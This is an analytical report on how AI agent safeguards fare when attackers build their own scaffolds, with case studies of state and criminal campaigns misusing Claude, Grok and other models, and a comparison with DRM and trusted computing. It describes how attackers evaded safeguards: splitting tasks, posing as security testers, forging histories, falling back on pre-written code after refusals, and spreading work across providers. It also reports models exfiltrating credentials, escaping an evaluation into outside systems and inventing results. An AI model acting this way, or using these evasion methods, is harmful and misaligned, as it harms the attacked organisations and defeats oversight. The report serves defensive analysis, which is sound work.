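# Which AI safeguards survive when the attacker controls the agent scaffold

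## What a scaffold does and who controls each safeguard

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on files, programs and networks. By itself, the model only takes in and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run and change the model. Providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to these hosted models. A customer's program reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for requests over the internet, and identifies its account with a secret string called an API key. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

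The rest of the agent is the scaffold, the software that writes the model's prompts, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Many engineers call it a "harness", and this report uses the two words interchangeably. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes a narrower usage, in which the "scaffold" is what developers assemble before a run and the "harness" is the software that executes it. The paper drops this distinction because running agents keep rebuilding what was assembled beforehand. What a model can do depends a good deal on its scaffold. The paper cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another.

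Much of the work on making agents safe has gone into scaffolds, and it helps people who want the protection. An attacker who wants to use an agent for a break-in can write a scaffold without these safeguards, as attackers already have. Safeguards that still constrain the attacker have to be in the model's training, on the provider's servers, in the account system, or in hardware that can prove what software is running.

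### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one turn of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine and has public source code. The user types a request, such as adding a diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold builds a prompt around it: standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and then the user's request. OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items and adds its own system message. Everything else comes from the user's side, so the person running the scaffold (the operator, from here on) can read, rewrite or delete all of the prompt except the provider's message.

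The model then replies on the provider's hardware, where the provider can inspect the whole prompt and reply. The provider can run a classifier, a separate model that scores text for prohibited content and can block it, or a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations for signs of prohibited use. The operator can't access the classifier, the probe, or the model's weights. The operator also may not be able to read everything the model produced. For example, OpenAI returns the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block, and Codex sends the block back with the next request without decrypting it.

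If the reply is a finished answer, the turn ends. Otherwise it contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command that prints the README. The command has no effect unless the scaffold runs it, and the scaffold can block or limit it. OpenAI runs a few tools itself, including web search, but for the rest it sees only the proposed action and what the scaffold later reports. The operator sees the action itself and can alter the command before it runs or the result afterwards.

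The scaffold appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back, and the cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times in one turn. Codex resends the full history with each request, so OpenAI's server doesn't need to store earlier ones. Anthropic's API works the same way by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers they may write the model's earlier replies themselves. This has honest uses, such as giving the model an example to follow, but it also means the operator can send a history that doesn't match what happened. Anthropic's older models also let the operator write the start of the next reply, called a "prefill", which the model then continues, but the API returns an error if a request to a newer model includes one.

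*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) formalizes the loop. At step *k*, the scaffold *H* gives the model *M* a context *c<sub>k</sub>*, and the model returns a response *r<sub>k</sub>* = *M*(*c<sub>k</sub>*). If *r<sub>k</sub>* contains a tool call, *H* executes it in the environment and includes the observation in the next context, *c*<sub>*k*+1</sub>. With a hosted model, the provider runs *M* and can read *c<sub>k</sub>* and *r<sub>k</sub>*. The operator controls *H*, most of the tools and usually the environment, so it writes nearly all of each context.

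### What the scaffold's safeguards do for an owner

The scaffold is a natural control point because every action passes through it, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Some of the controls that engineers put there are harder to bypass than others.

The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, is the weakest safeguard. An operator might use it to tell the model never to submit an expense claim without confirmation, and the model usually complies, but no other software enforces the rule. Tool permissions are stronger because the scaffold sorts actions into those it runs at once, those it asks a person about and those it blocks. A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and programs that the agent's commands can reach, whatever the model proposes. Gertler and colleagues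 treat permissions and sandboxes separately because they can fail independently. An agent in an intact sandbox can still destroy the work in its own folder, and approval rules can't contain a process that has already escaped. Action checks use a set of rules or a second model to review a proposed action before it runs, human approval has a person review it, and logs let the owner work out afterwards what went wrong.

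Human approval is weaker in practice than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. A sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic has since added an automatic check that approves safer actions without asking the user, and reports that the check catches roughly 83% of the agent's overeager behaviour before it takes effect.

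In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security evaluation and into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a test the company built afterwards to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. With the production scaffold and system prompt, the rate of such compromises could fall below 1% of the level measured with the lighter prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they cover a single evaluation. The reduction is still large for a change that doesn't require retraining the model, but an operator who strips down the scaffold loses it.

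An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that Claude may follow a harmful instruction when it comes from the user. A researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told it to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials out of reach. A company can protect its staff this way, but an attacker who owns the machine configures the environment and can remove these controls.

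### Parallax: a strong boundary for whoever installs it

Even the most carefully separated designs depend on the owner in the same way. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) splits an agent into two processes. One handles the conversation with the model and can only propose actions. The other, called the engine, holds the tools and a validator called Shield, which examines each proposal before anything runs. Shield starts with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored login keys. Next come a pattern matcher and a small trained classifier, then a separate language model with a daily limit on calls, and finally a human. If any stage crashes or times out, Shield blocks the action.

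Fokou tested the boundary as if the attacker already controlled the model. The test program bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to Shield, including disguised commands, chains of innocent-looking steps and attacks on Shield itself. In its default setting, Shield blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and allowed all 50 of the legitimate actions that Fokou used as a control. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, which few users would tolerate. These results probably make Shield look somewhat better than it is, because early tests exposed gaps that Fokou closed with new rules and patterns before taking the final measurements. The method is still sound, because a defence that holds when the model is fully compromised doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

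Parallax's security depends on its engine. Fokou assumes an adversary who can feed the agent any text but cannot run code on the host outside the agent, alter the engine's program file or tamper with its delivery, and grants that the whole security model fails if someone compromises the engine. An attacker who writes the scaffold doesn't need to compromise the engine, because they can run the agent on their own host without Parallax. Fokou's baseline run, with Shield switched off, approximates that situation fairly well, and all 280 harmful actions went through.

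Fokou built Parallax to protect users from hijacked agents, so this is not a criticism of it. Other work on the problem sets the same limits on the attacker. Lin and colleagues, whose layered defence cut attack success by about 42% on average compared with an unprotected agent, exclude an adversary who can modify the weights or the scaffold's code. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for scaffold safety, assumes that the system prompt and the underlying platform are in trusted hands. These results are evidence about attacks on an agent, and they transfer poorly to cases where the attacker runs the agent and uses it to attack others.

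### Three cases and one test

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, who build the underlying models; deployers, who serve agents to users and can sandbox and monitor them; the makers of tools and harnesses; third parties that agents deal with, such as merchants and websites; and users, who decide what permissions to grant. The Forum explicitly excludes malicious actors who use agents for cyberattacks. Such an attacker is deployer, harness maker and user at once, so only the model's developer, any company hosting the model, and the third parties under attack still have a reason to maintain safeguards.

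How much the developer or provider can do depends on how the attacker accesses the model. In the simplest case, the attacker's own scaffold calls a hosted model through the API. The attacker chooses which safeguards the scaffold includes, but the provider still controls the weights and the checks on its servers, and can close the account.

An attacker may instead use the provider's own client, the app or command-line program that the provider distributes. Whether this gives the provider more control depends on where the client runs. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software flaws, warns that a server shouldn't rely on its client for protection, because an attacker can modify the client. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. A malicious file in a user's folder carried an attacker's API key, and Claude followed the file's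 instructions and uploaded the user's documents to the attacker's account. Anthropic's fix was a filter that rejects foreign keys. It runs on the user's machine because, from the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other API client. The filter protects honest users well, but a dishonest user could remove it. The server could not detect this without attestation, which lets a client prove what software it is running.

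Some products avoid this weakness by having the provider run the agent loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes one, Managed Agents, in which the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails while Anthropic runs the loop and records every model call, tool call and result. The provider then has its own record of the run, which it lacks when a customer's scaffold supplies the history. But Anthropic also sells direct access to the model, so customers who dislike this arrangement can build their own loop instead.

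An operator who downloads the weights computes *M* as well as running *H*, and no outside company reads the prompts, scores the replies or has an account it could suspend. Any remaining safeguard is in the weights, and its value depends on its tamper resistance, meaning how well it survives deliberate changes to them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

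In each of these cases, a safeguard has to withstand attempts by the person running the scaffold (the operator) to remove it, forge its inputs, or go elsewhere. The operator can easily delete a system prompt but cannot remove a classifier on the provider's server. The operator can, however, forge most of the conversation that classifier reads, including the stated purpose, the earlier replies and the reported results of actions. The only part the operator cannot fake is the model's new reply, because the provider has it first, though a misleading context may well shape that reply.

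An attacker can go elsewhere by switching to a provider with looser checks or to an open-weight model. The drawback is mainly lost capability, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A safeguard that cannot be removed or fooled may therefore matter a great deal against an attacker who needs the best model, but it may only lead an attacker to switch models if last year's model could handle the task.

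The table groups safeguards by where they run and applies the test to each group. Verified access means giving riskier capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

| Where it runs | Safeguards | Can the operator remove it? | Can the operator forge its inputs? | Can the operator go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own scaffold | System prompt, tool permissions, sandbox, action checks, human approval, logs | Yes, or never install it | Yes | No need |
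| The provider's client on the user's machine | The same, as the provider ships them | Yes, by changing the client | Yes | Yes, to a home-made scaffold |
| An agent loop on the provider's servers | Provider-run loop, session record | No | Partly: the customer sets the task and the tools | Yes, to the plain API |
| A hosted model's weights | Trained refusals | No | Yes: the operator writes most of the context | Yes, to another provider or open weights |
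| The provider's checking systems | Classifiers, probes, usage monitoring | No | Partly: the history, but not the model's new reply | Yes, to another provider or open weights |
| The provider's account system | Bans, verified access | No | Partly: with a false identity or a stolen key | Yes, to another provider or open weights |
| Downloaded weights | Trained refusals, tamper-resistant training | Often, with effort that varies | Yes | Yes, to another open-weight model |

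## How attackers have used their own scaffolds

Since late 2025, AI companies and security firms have published evidence of attackers building their own scaffolds, from state espionage services to a lone activist. Most documented cases involve hosted models, partly because providers can see and report that kind of misuse.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labeled GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

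The group wrote a framework that used Claude Code as a component. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and handed them to separate Claude agents. It also stored their results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Most of the agents' tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the group focused its own engineering on connecting them to the model.

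Splitting the work also hid its purpose. In this tactic, usually called decomposition, the attacker breaks a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and the agent handling one request doesn't see the wider attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude had little to check this against, because the operators wrote most of what it read.

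Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an attacker spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

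The estimate that 80–90% of operations were automated is based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person works that fast, so the automation was real, but the percentage is a poor measure of how much the few human decisions mattered. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work.

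The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days the company mapped it, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations. But the bans came after the break-ins, and banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Outside researchers have had little chance to check these findings, because Anthropic published them without technical indicators such as network addresses.

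### A year of banned accounts

A single campaign is little evidence of how common such attacks are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's public database of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, using an Anthropic method that adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Because these parts are added and not multiplied, an account can score fairly high without any known victim. The score ranks accounts by how much they should concern defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

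The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, and some of the data support this. Use of Claude for account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist inside a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

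The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. They selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because these had left enough detail to analyse, and the risk score relies partly on Anthropic's own classifiers. If Anthropic got better at detecting dangerous activity during the year, that alone could change which accounts entered the study and how high they scored, so the trend is plausible but its size is uncertain.

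Most of the accounts also used Claude for less dramatic work than GTG-1002 did. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 ATT&CK techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of techniques is a poor guide to danger. The full data support this, since technique count and risk score correlate only weakly (*r* = 0.27). They also argue that the scaffold increasingly separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, calls scaffolding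 the "more durable differentiator". The evidence for this claim about scaffolds comes largely from GTG-1002. ATT&CK has no category for an agent that chains the stages of an attack together, so the researchers couldn't use it to count such scaffolds in the other accounts.

Of the actors in the study, 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's own client. Many attackers therefore build around the provider's client instead of replacing it. This makes sense because the client already handles files, commands and long conversations well, and Anthropic keeps improving it. An attacker can add instructions and tools, or write an outer program that runs many sessions at once, as GTG-1002 did. The client's permission prompts and sandbox then do little to protect the victims.

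Many of the attackers counted in the 80% figure probably used Claude Code as an ordinary coding tool to write malware, without an elaborate scaffold. The figure may also be too high because a long coding session leaves more detail to analyse than a short chat. Attackers also use ready-made clients from other companies. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own machines, which ran applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

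Removing the client from the market would probably not help much, because Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk among actors who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools.

### Two operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what capable attackers have done with scaffolds rather than what attackers typically do.

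Anthropic links one group, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and automated much of its phishing, server set-up and data theft. Its agents also watched for signs that security products had begun to detect the group's malware, then reworked it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to detect a tool, because the attacker had to rebuild it by hand. Automated rebuilding could remove that advantage, although Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory".

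People still made each targeting decision in GTG-20006's intrusions, but otherwise they stepped in mainly to refine the stored instructions that drove Claude Code. This group too had therefore built its system around Anthropic's client. Its thefts included more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority.

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and saved records let a later session continue where an earlier one had stopped. The system kept researching software flaws while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Some of these were unconfirmed, but the group did confirm, in its own lab, several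 previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The operators were more involved in the break-ins, which they concentrated on victims inside China.

All the cyber operations Anthropic describes used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which carry additional safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because attackers may not have needed the stronger models and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

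### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to develop its own framework in 2025, but by 2026 attackers could download one. Much of this software is made for penetration testing, in which an organization pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals can use the same software to automate their own attacks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported an early example in May. An attacker with suspected links to China deployed two ready-made agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the target's exposed systems and used it to choose its next tool. The other looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google sees this combination as a move towards attacks that can grow with little human oversight. But it also reports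 that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

By September, Anthropic had found several operations that ran on public frameworks such as PentAGI, or on software derived from them. Anthropic says these frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002 had built. One user, a French-speaking activist working alone with stolen API keys, attacked European political parties, media and related organizations, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic attributes such results mainly to cheaper labour, since none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new kind of attack.

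Other attackers use neither the provider's client nor a public framework. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns. This is a complete agent loop, with the malware as the scaffold and the victim's phone as the environment. Google could still act because the malware depended on a hosted model, and it disabled the assets associated with the activity.

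Withdrawing a public framework can slow its development, but it doesn't take the software away from anyone who already has it. The security company ThreatBook discontinued its AI penetration-testing tool in November 2026 after attackers abused it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Independent versions remained available.

### CyberCartel and its mix of models

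An attacker's scaffold can also call models from several providers, so that no single company sees the whole operation. The best-documented case is CyberCartel, a criminal group whose members have targeted Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, published in October 2026, describes a system of the same name that the group built on PentAGI. The system combined Claude from Anthropic, Grok from xAI and Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Four Claude agents debated targets and methods in different roles, and one of them made the final decision as arbiter. Grok agents helped to collect the stolen data.

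Straiker sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings. But its evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the attackers' own working environment: scripts, model configurations and a database of 4,493 records, including passwords and API keys. A provider investigating the same group would have seen only the requests that reached its own model.

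The system could also keep running when a model refused a step. Smith (2026), in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks*, cites Straiker's findings that the operators presented their requests as authorized security tests. Some models refused and others didn't, for reasons Straiker couldn't determine. When a model refused, the scaffold switched to attack code that the group had written in advance. This code was only a fallback, though. Straiker told Smith that AI had generated all of the more than 270 attack reports it found, and that it saw no evidence of manual work.

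News coverage made the campaign sound more successful than the evidence shows. In its headline, Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that the group stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* more carefully describes attacks "against" more than 400 targets. Smith explains that this is the number of targets, not confirmed breaches. Straiker hasn't disclosed how many attacks succeeded or how much money the victims lost, and it didn't validate the outcome for any individual target.

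According to Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026), Anthropic disabled a compromised Claude credential, while xAI was still analysing the activity Straiker had reported. Anthropic acted after Straiker contacted it, which suggests its own monitoring had missed at least part of the operation. A ban by Anthropic also does not stop the same scaffold from calling Grok or Kimi.

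### Why the full scale is unknown

The public record includes only attackers whom somebody noticed, so it probably underrepresents careful ones, though nobody can say by how much. Providers find accounts whose behaviour sets off their detection systems, and outside researchers often depend on attackers' mistakes. CyberCartel's security lapse let Straiker in. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes four more groups that the security firm CrowdStrike could study because they had all left their AI infrastructure openly accessible on web servers.

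Attackers also don't need much skill with scaffolds to succeed. Two of CrowdStrike's four groups had sophisticated harnesses, but the other two showed less technical skill and still compromised multiple targets. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. In several of the most serious compromises among Anthropic's own cases, a person directed every step. An automated scaffold lets an attacker reach more victims with less work, but the damage to each victim also depends on other things.

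The four groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. Anthropic publishes detailed investigations and, as it acknowledges, sees only the use of its own models, so Claude's prominence in the published cases doesn't establish that attackers prefer it. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, evidence has to come from the victims or the attacker's mistakes.

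Evidence from an attack may not be enough to identify the model used. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. It concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped produce the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, but the code's style wasn't enough to establish which other model the group had used.

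Adding up the published cases would not give a reliable total either, because different firms may be describing the same attackers under different names. Trend Micro and Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, each report two AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America. Three of the countries named in CrowdStrike's findings are also in that region. Trend Micro thinks its two groups are probably separate despite their very similar tactics, while Unit 42 presents its findings as support for earlier work by others.

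The most reliable figure is still the 832 accounts, which is a minimum for one provider over one year. Anthropic banned more accounts for malicious cyber activity in that period than the study includes, and the study could not include accounts the company never caught.

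## What digital rights management and trusted computing teach

Companies have tried before to control software running on machines they don't own. Digital rights management (DRM) limits what people can do with films, music and programs after buying them. Its designers had to give each customer the locked content, the key and a player that used the key, and still keep the customer from making a copy. The player has to unlock a film to show it, so the customer already has everything needed to copy it.

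A media player that enforces DRM is a trusted client, meaning a program that runs on the customer's machine but enforces the company's rules. An AI provider that puts safeguards in its own agent client also relies on a trusted client. Trusted clients have mostly failed in DRM, but some of the companies that used them did well anyway, and the reasons are relevant to which AI safeguards can work.

### DVDs, high-definition discs and HDCP

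Film studios held back digital releases until they had some protection against copying, according to the US appeals court ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2d Cir. 2001). In mid-1996, electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for them, which encrypted the film on a DVD and gave only licensed players the keys. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, worked out how CSS operated. He and two others wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, and he posted it on his website, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002). The studios couldn't replace CSS without abandoning the players and discs that already depended on it.

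The designers of the next system, AACS, expected leaks. AACS protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, and its licensing body could revoke a player's keys so that they would not open new discs. Attackers published AACS keys in early 2007. The licensing body revoked the exposed keys, and people with the affected software players had to update them to watch new releases. Within weeks, attackers had published a key for the new discs. Even after revocation, the old keys still opened the discs already sold.

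Intel's HDCP encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. A central authority used one secret master key to create each device's key. In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online, and TechSpot's *Leaked HDCP master key is real, but it's no big deal* reports that Intel confirmed it was genuine. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that anyone who had the master key could decrypt the signal or build a device that passed as licensed. Revoking a rogue device's key would achieve little, because its maker could generate another. Researchers had described this weakness in 2001.

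The HDCP leak had less effect than the DVD break. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, relayed one explanation, that copying films with the key required custom hardware, while DeCSS was a program anyone could download. Princeton CITP expected the large manufacturers to keep buying licences and judged that HDCP had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

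### The darknet argument

The best-known explanation of why DRM fails is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from handing discs to friends to peer-to-peer networks. They assumed that some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if doing so is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link those people.

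If these assumptions hold, DRM has to withstand the most skilled customer, because once one expert removes it from a film and shares the result, everyone else can download the unprotected copy.

Biddle and colleagues also asked whether breaking one player helps an attacker break others. They called a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a method that defeats one player defeats all others of its type. Their example was CSS, because DeCSS, the code that broke it, spread through websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts. In a strong system, an attacker who breaks one player learns nothing useful about the rest. This reduces the damage to future releases, but it doesn't stop the spread of a film that has already leaked from the broken player.

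How much a break matters depends on how fast copies spread. The paper argues that even sophisticated DRM is useless if the sharing network is perfectly efficient, while even weak DRM works very well if people share only within small, separate groups. It also discusses satellite television, where people can share the key instead of the programs. Operators changed their keys every few seconds to make a stolen one less useful, but their exposure still grew with the number of customers using the same key, which could be millions of homes for a satellite broadcast.

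According to the paper, existing DRM systems appeared successful because they typically lasted for months or years, but they mostly protected content of little interest that people could also get unprotected. DVD encryption did protect valuable content, and people broke it soon after ordinary computers and networks became able to handle video.

### What DRM achieved anyway

DVDs sold very well despite DeCSS. Biddle and colleagues thought that sellers who compete with free copies have to offer convenience and a low price, and that stronger DRM might reduce sales by making the paid version less useful than the pirated one. Most customers found a reasonably priced disc easier than an illegal copy, so the studios didn't need copy protection that stopped everyone.

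Publishers didn't always need DRM that lasted. A new film or game usually earns much of its money soon after release, so protection that holds through that period has paid for itself even if somebody breaks it later. It is therefore too harsh to judge DRM by whether it eventually failed.

Game consoles have resisted copying better than PCs have, some of them for years. The manufacturer designs the hardware and the operating system and approves the games, so it can check the software at several stages. It can also ban a modified console from its online service. The ban works even after the owner has defeated every check on the machine, because the service runs on the manufacturer's servers.

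Online games keep the shared world on the company's servers, and players reach each other through those servers, so a customer who takes apart the program on their own computer still doesn't have the game. This makes the game much harder to copy, and the company has no decryption key to hide on the customer's computer. Players can still cheat, because the server has to act on the data each player's program sends.

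Companies could also turn to the courts. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits circumventing copy protection or supplying tools for doing so. *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking* (Hilden, 2001) reports that the court in the *Corley* case held that the publisher of a hacker magazine could not post DeCSS or even link to it. DeCSS remained easy to find, but the law had more force against businesses. In 2010, Intel pointed to it as a remedy against anyone who sold devices built on the leaked HDCP key.

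Biddle and colleagues considered legal action the most powerful threat to file sharing in general. It had effectively shut down the early music sites and Napster, a file-sharing service, because each had a central operator that copyright owners could pursue. Networks without an operator were harder to stop. Anti-circumvention rules for AI would probably have a similarly uneven effect. A group that is already committing espionage or bank fraud has little more to fear from a ban on removing safeguards, while a company that distributes altered models or sells access to them could lose its business.

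### Palladium and the owner as adversary

All four of the paper's authors also worked on Microsoft's attempt to solve the trusted-client problem in hardware. Peter Biddle began looking for new ways to protect content on PCs in 1997, and the project that followed became public in June 2002 as Palladium. It relied on an industry alliance's specifications for a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The alliance later became known as the Trusted Computing Group, and the broader effort was called "trusted computing".

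*Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes four features of the design. Hardware would stop programs from reading each other's memory and protect what a user typed and saw from spying software. "Sealed storage" would tie encrypted data to one program on one machine, so a copy would be useless anywhere else. Remote attestation would let a server require proof of what software a PC was running.

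Together these features would have fixed the weakness that defeated DVD copy protection. Anderson (2003), in *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, gives the example of Disney selling a film online. Disney's server would require proof that the customer's PC was running an approved, unaltered player before sending the film in a form that only this player could open.

Without attestation, a server has to rely on what a client reports about itself. Schoen recalls that MSN, Microsoft's internet service, briefly refused to serve web pages to rival browsers, and that people got around this by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Anthropic's servers likewise had to rely on what Cowork reported.

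Schoen, Anderson and Stallman all objected to trusted computing because it took control away from the computer's owner, though they worried about different consequences. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was mainly concerned with the power it would give whoever ran the infrastructure. He imagined a law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients and wanted to switch word processors. The firm would need each client's permission to move the files, so in practice it would stay with Microsoft and pay more. He also thought courts could order software companies to delete documents from other people's machines.

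The free-software activist Richard Stallman saw the loss of control as the harm itself. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he renamed trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it would make a computer systematically disobey its owner.

Schoen's objection was narrower. He thought most of the new hardware would improve security and attestation was useful for finding out whether a virus had altered a machine. But he objected that the design didn't distinguish an intruder's changes from the owner's deliberate ones. His proposed remedy was owner override, an early version of which appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Owner override would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it report whatever software they chose. A virus couldn't do this, so a bank could still use attestation to learn that a customer's machine was infected, but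 not to force the customer to run a particular browser.

Schoen acknowledged that with owner override, attestation could no longer stop people from cheating in online games, and a research project couldn't use it to verify calculations done on strangers' computers. In both cases the owner may be the one cheating, and the same is true of an attacker with a homemade scaffold. Attestation with an override would be worthless against that attacker, who could report running the provider's approved client. The hardware can't distinguish dishonest owners from honest ones, so a provider that wants to restrict attackers has to restrict everyone. The provider could then use the same check to exclude a competitor's scaffold.

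The industry didn't adopt the owner override, and Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had so far resisted it. *TCPA rebuttal*, an IBM author's personal view, defends the technology as a neutral tool and compares its critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists might use it. The author also called DRM "stupid, because it can never be effective". The comparison with encryption is a fair answer to people who rejected the hardware outright, but a weaker one to Schoen, who wanted to keep the hardware and change who controlled its reports.

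Microsoft never shipped Palladium as planned. It released only part of it with Windows Vista, the disk-encryption feature BitLocker, which can protect the computer's owner by using the TPM to check that nobody has tampered with the startup files. By 2015 Stallman had concluded that the TPM was a "total failure" as a basis for DRM and that the existing chips weren't dangerous.

He withdrew that reassurance in 2022 because the newer TPM2 does support remote attestation. By then Google was also using attestation to confirm that Android phones ran an official version of the system, and some banking apps refused to work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. The critics were therefore wrong about how soon this would happen and, at first, about which devices it would affect. Those banking apps shut out people who had changed the software on their own phones, which is the situation Schoen had described.

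### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

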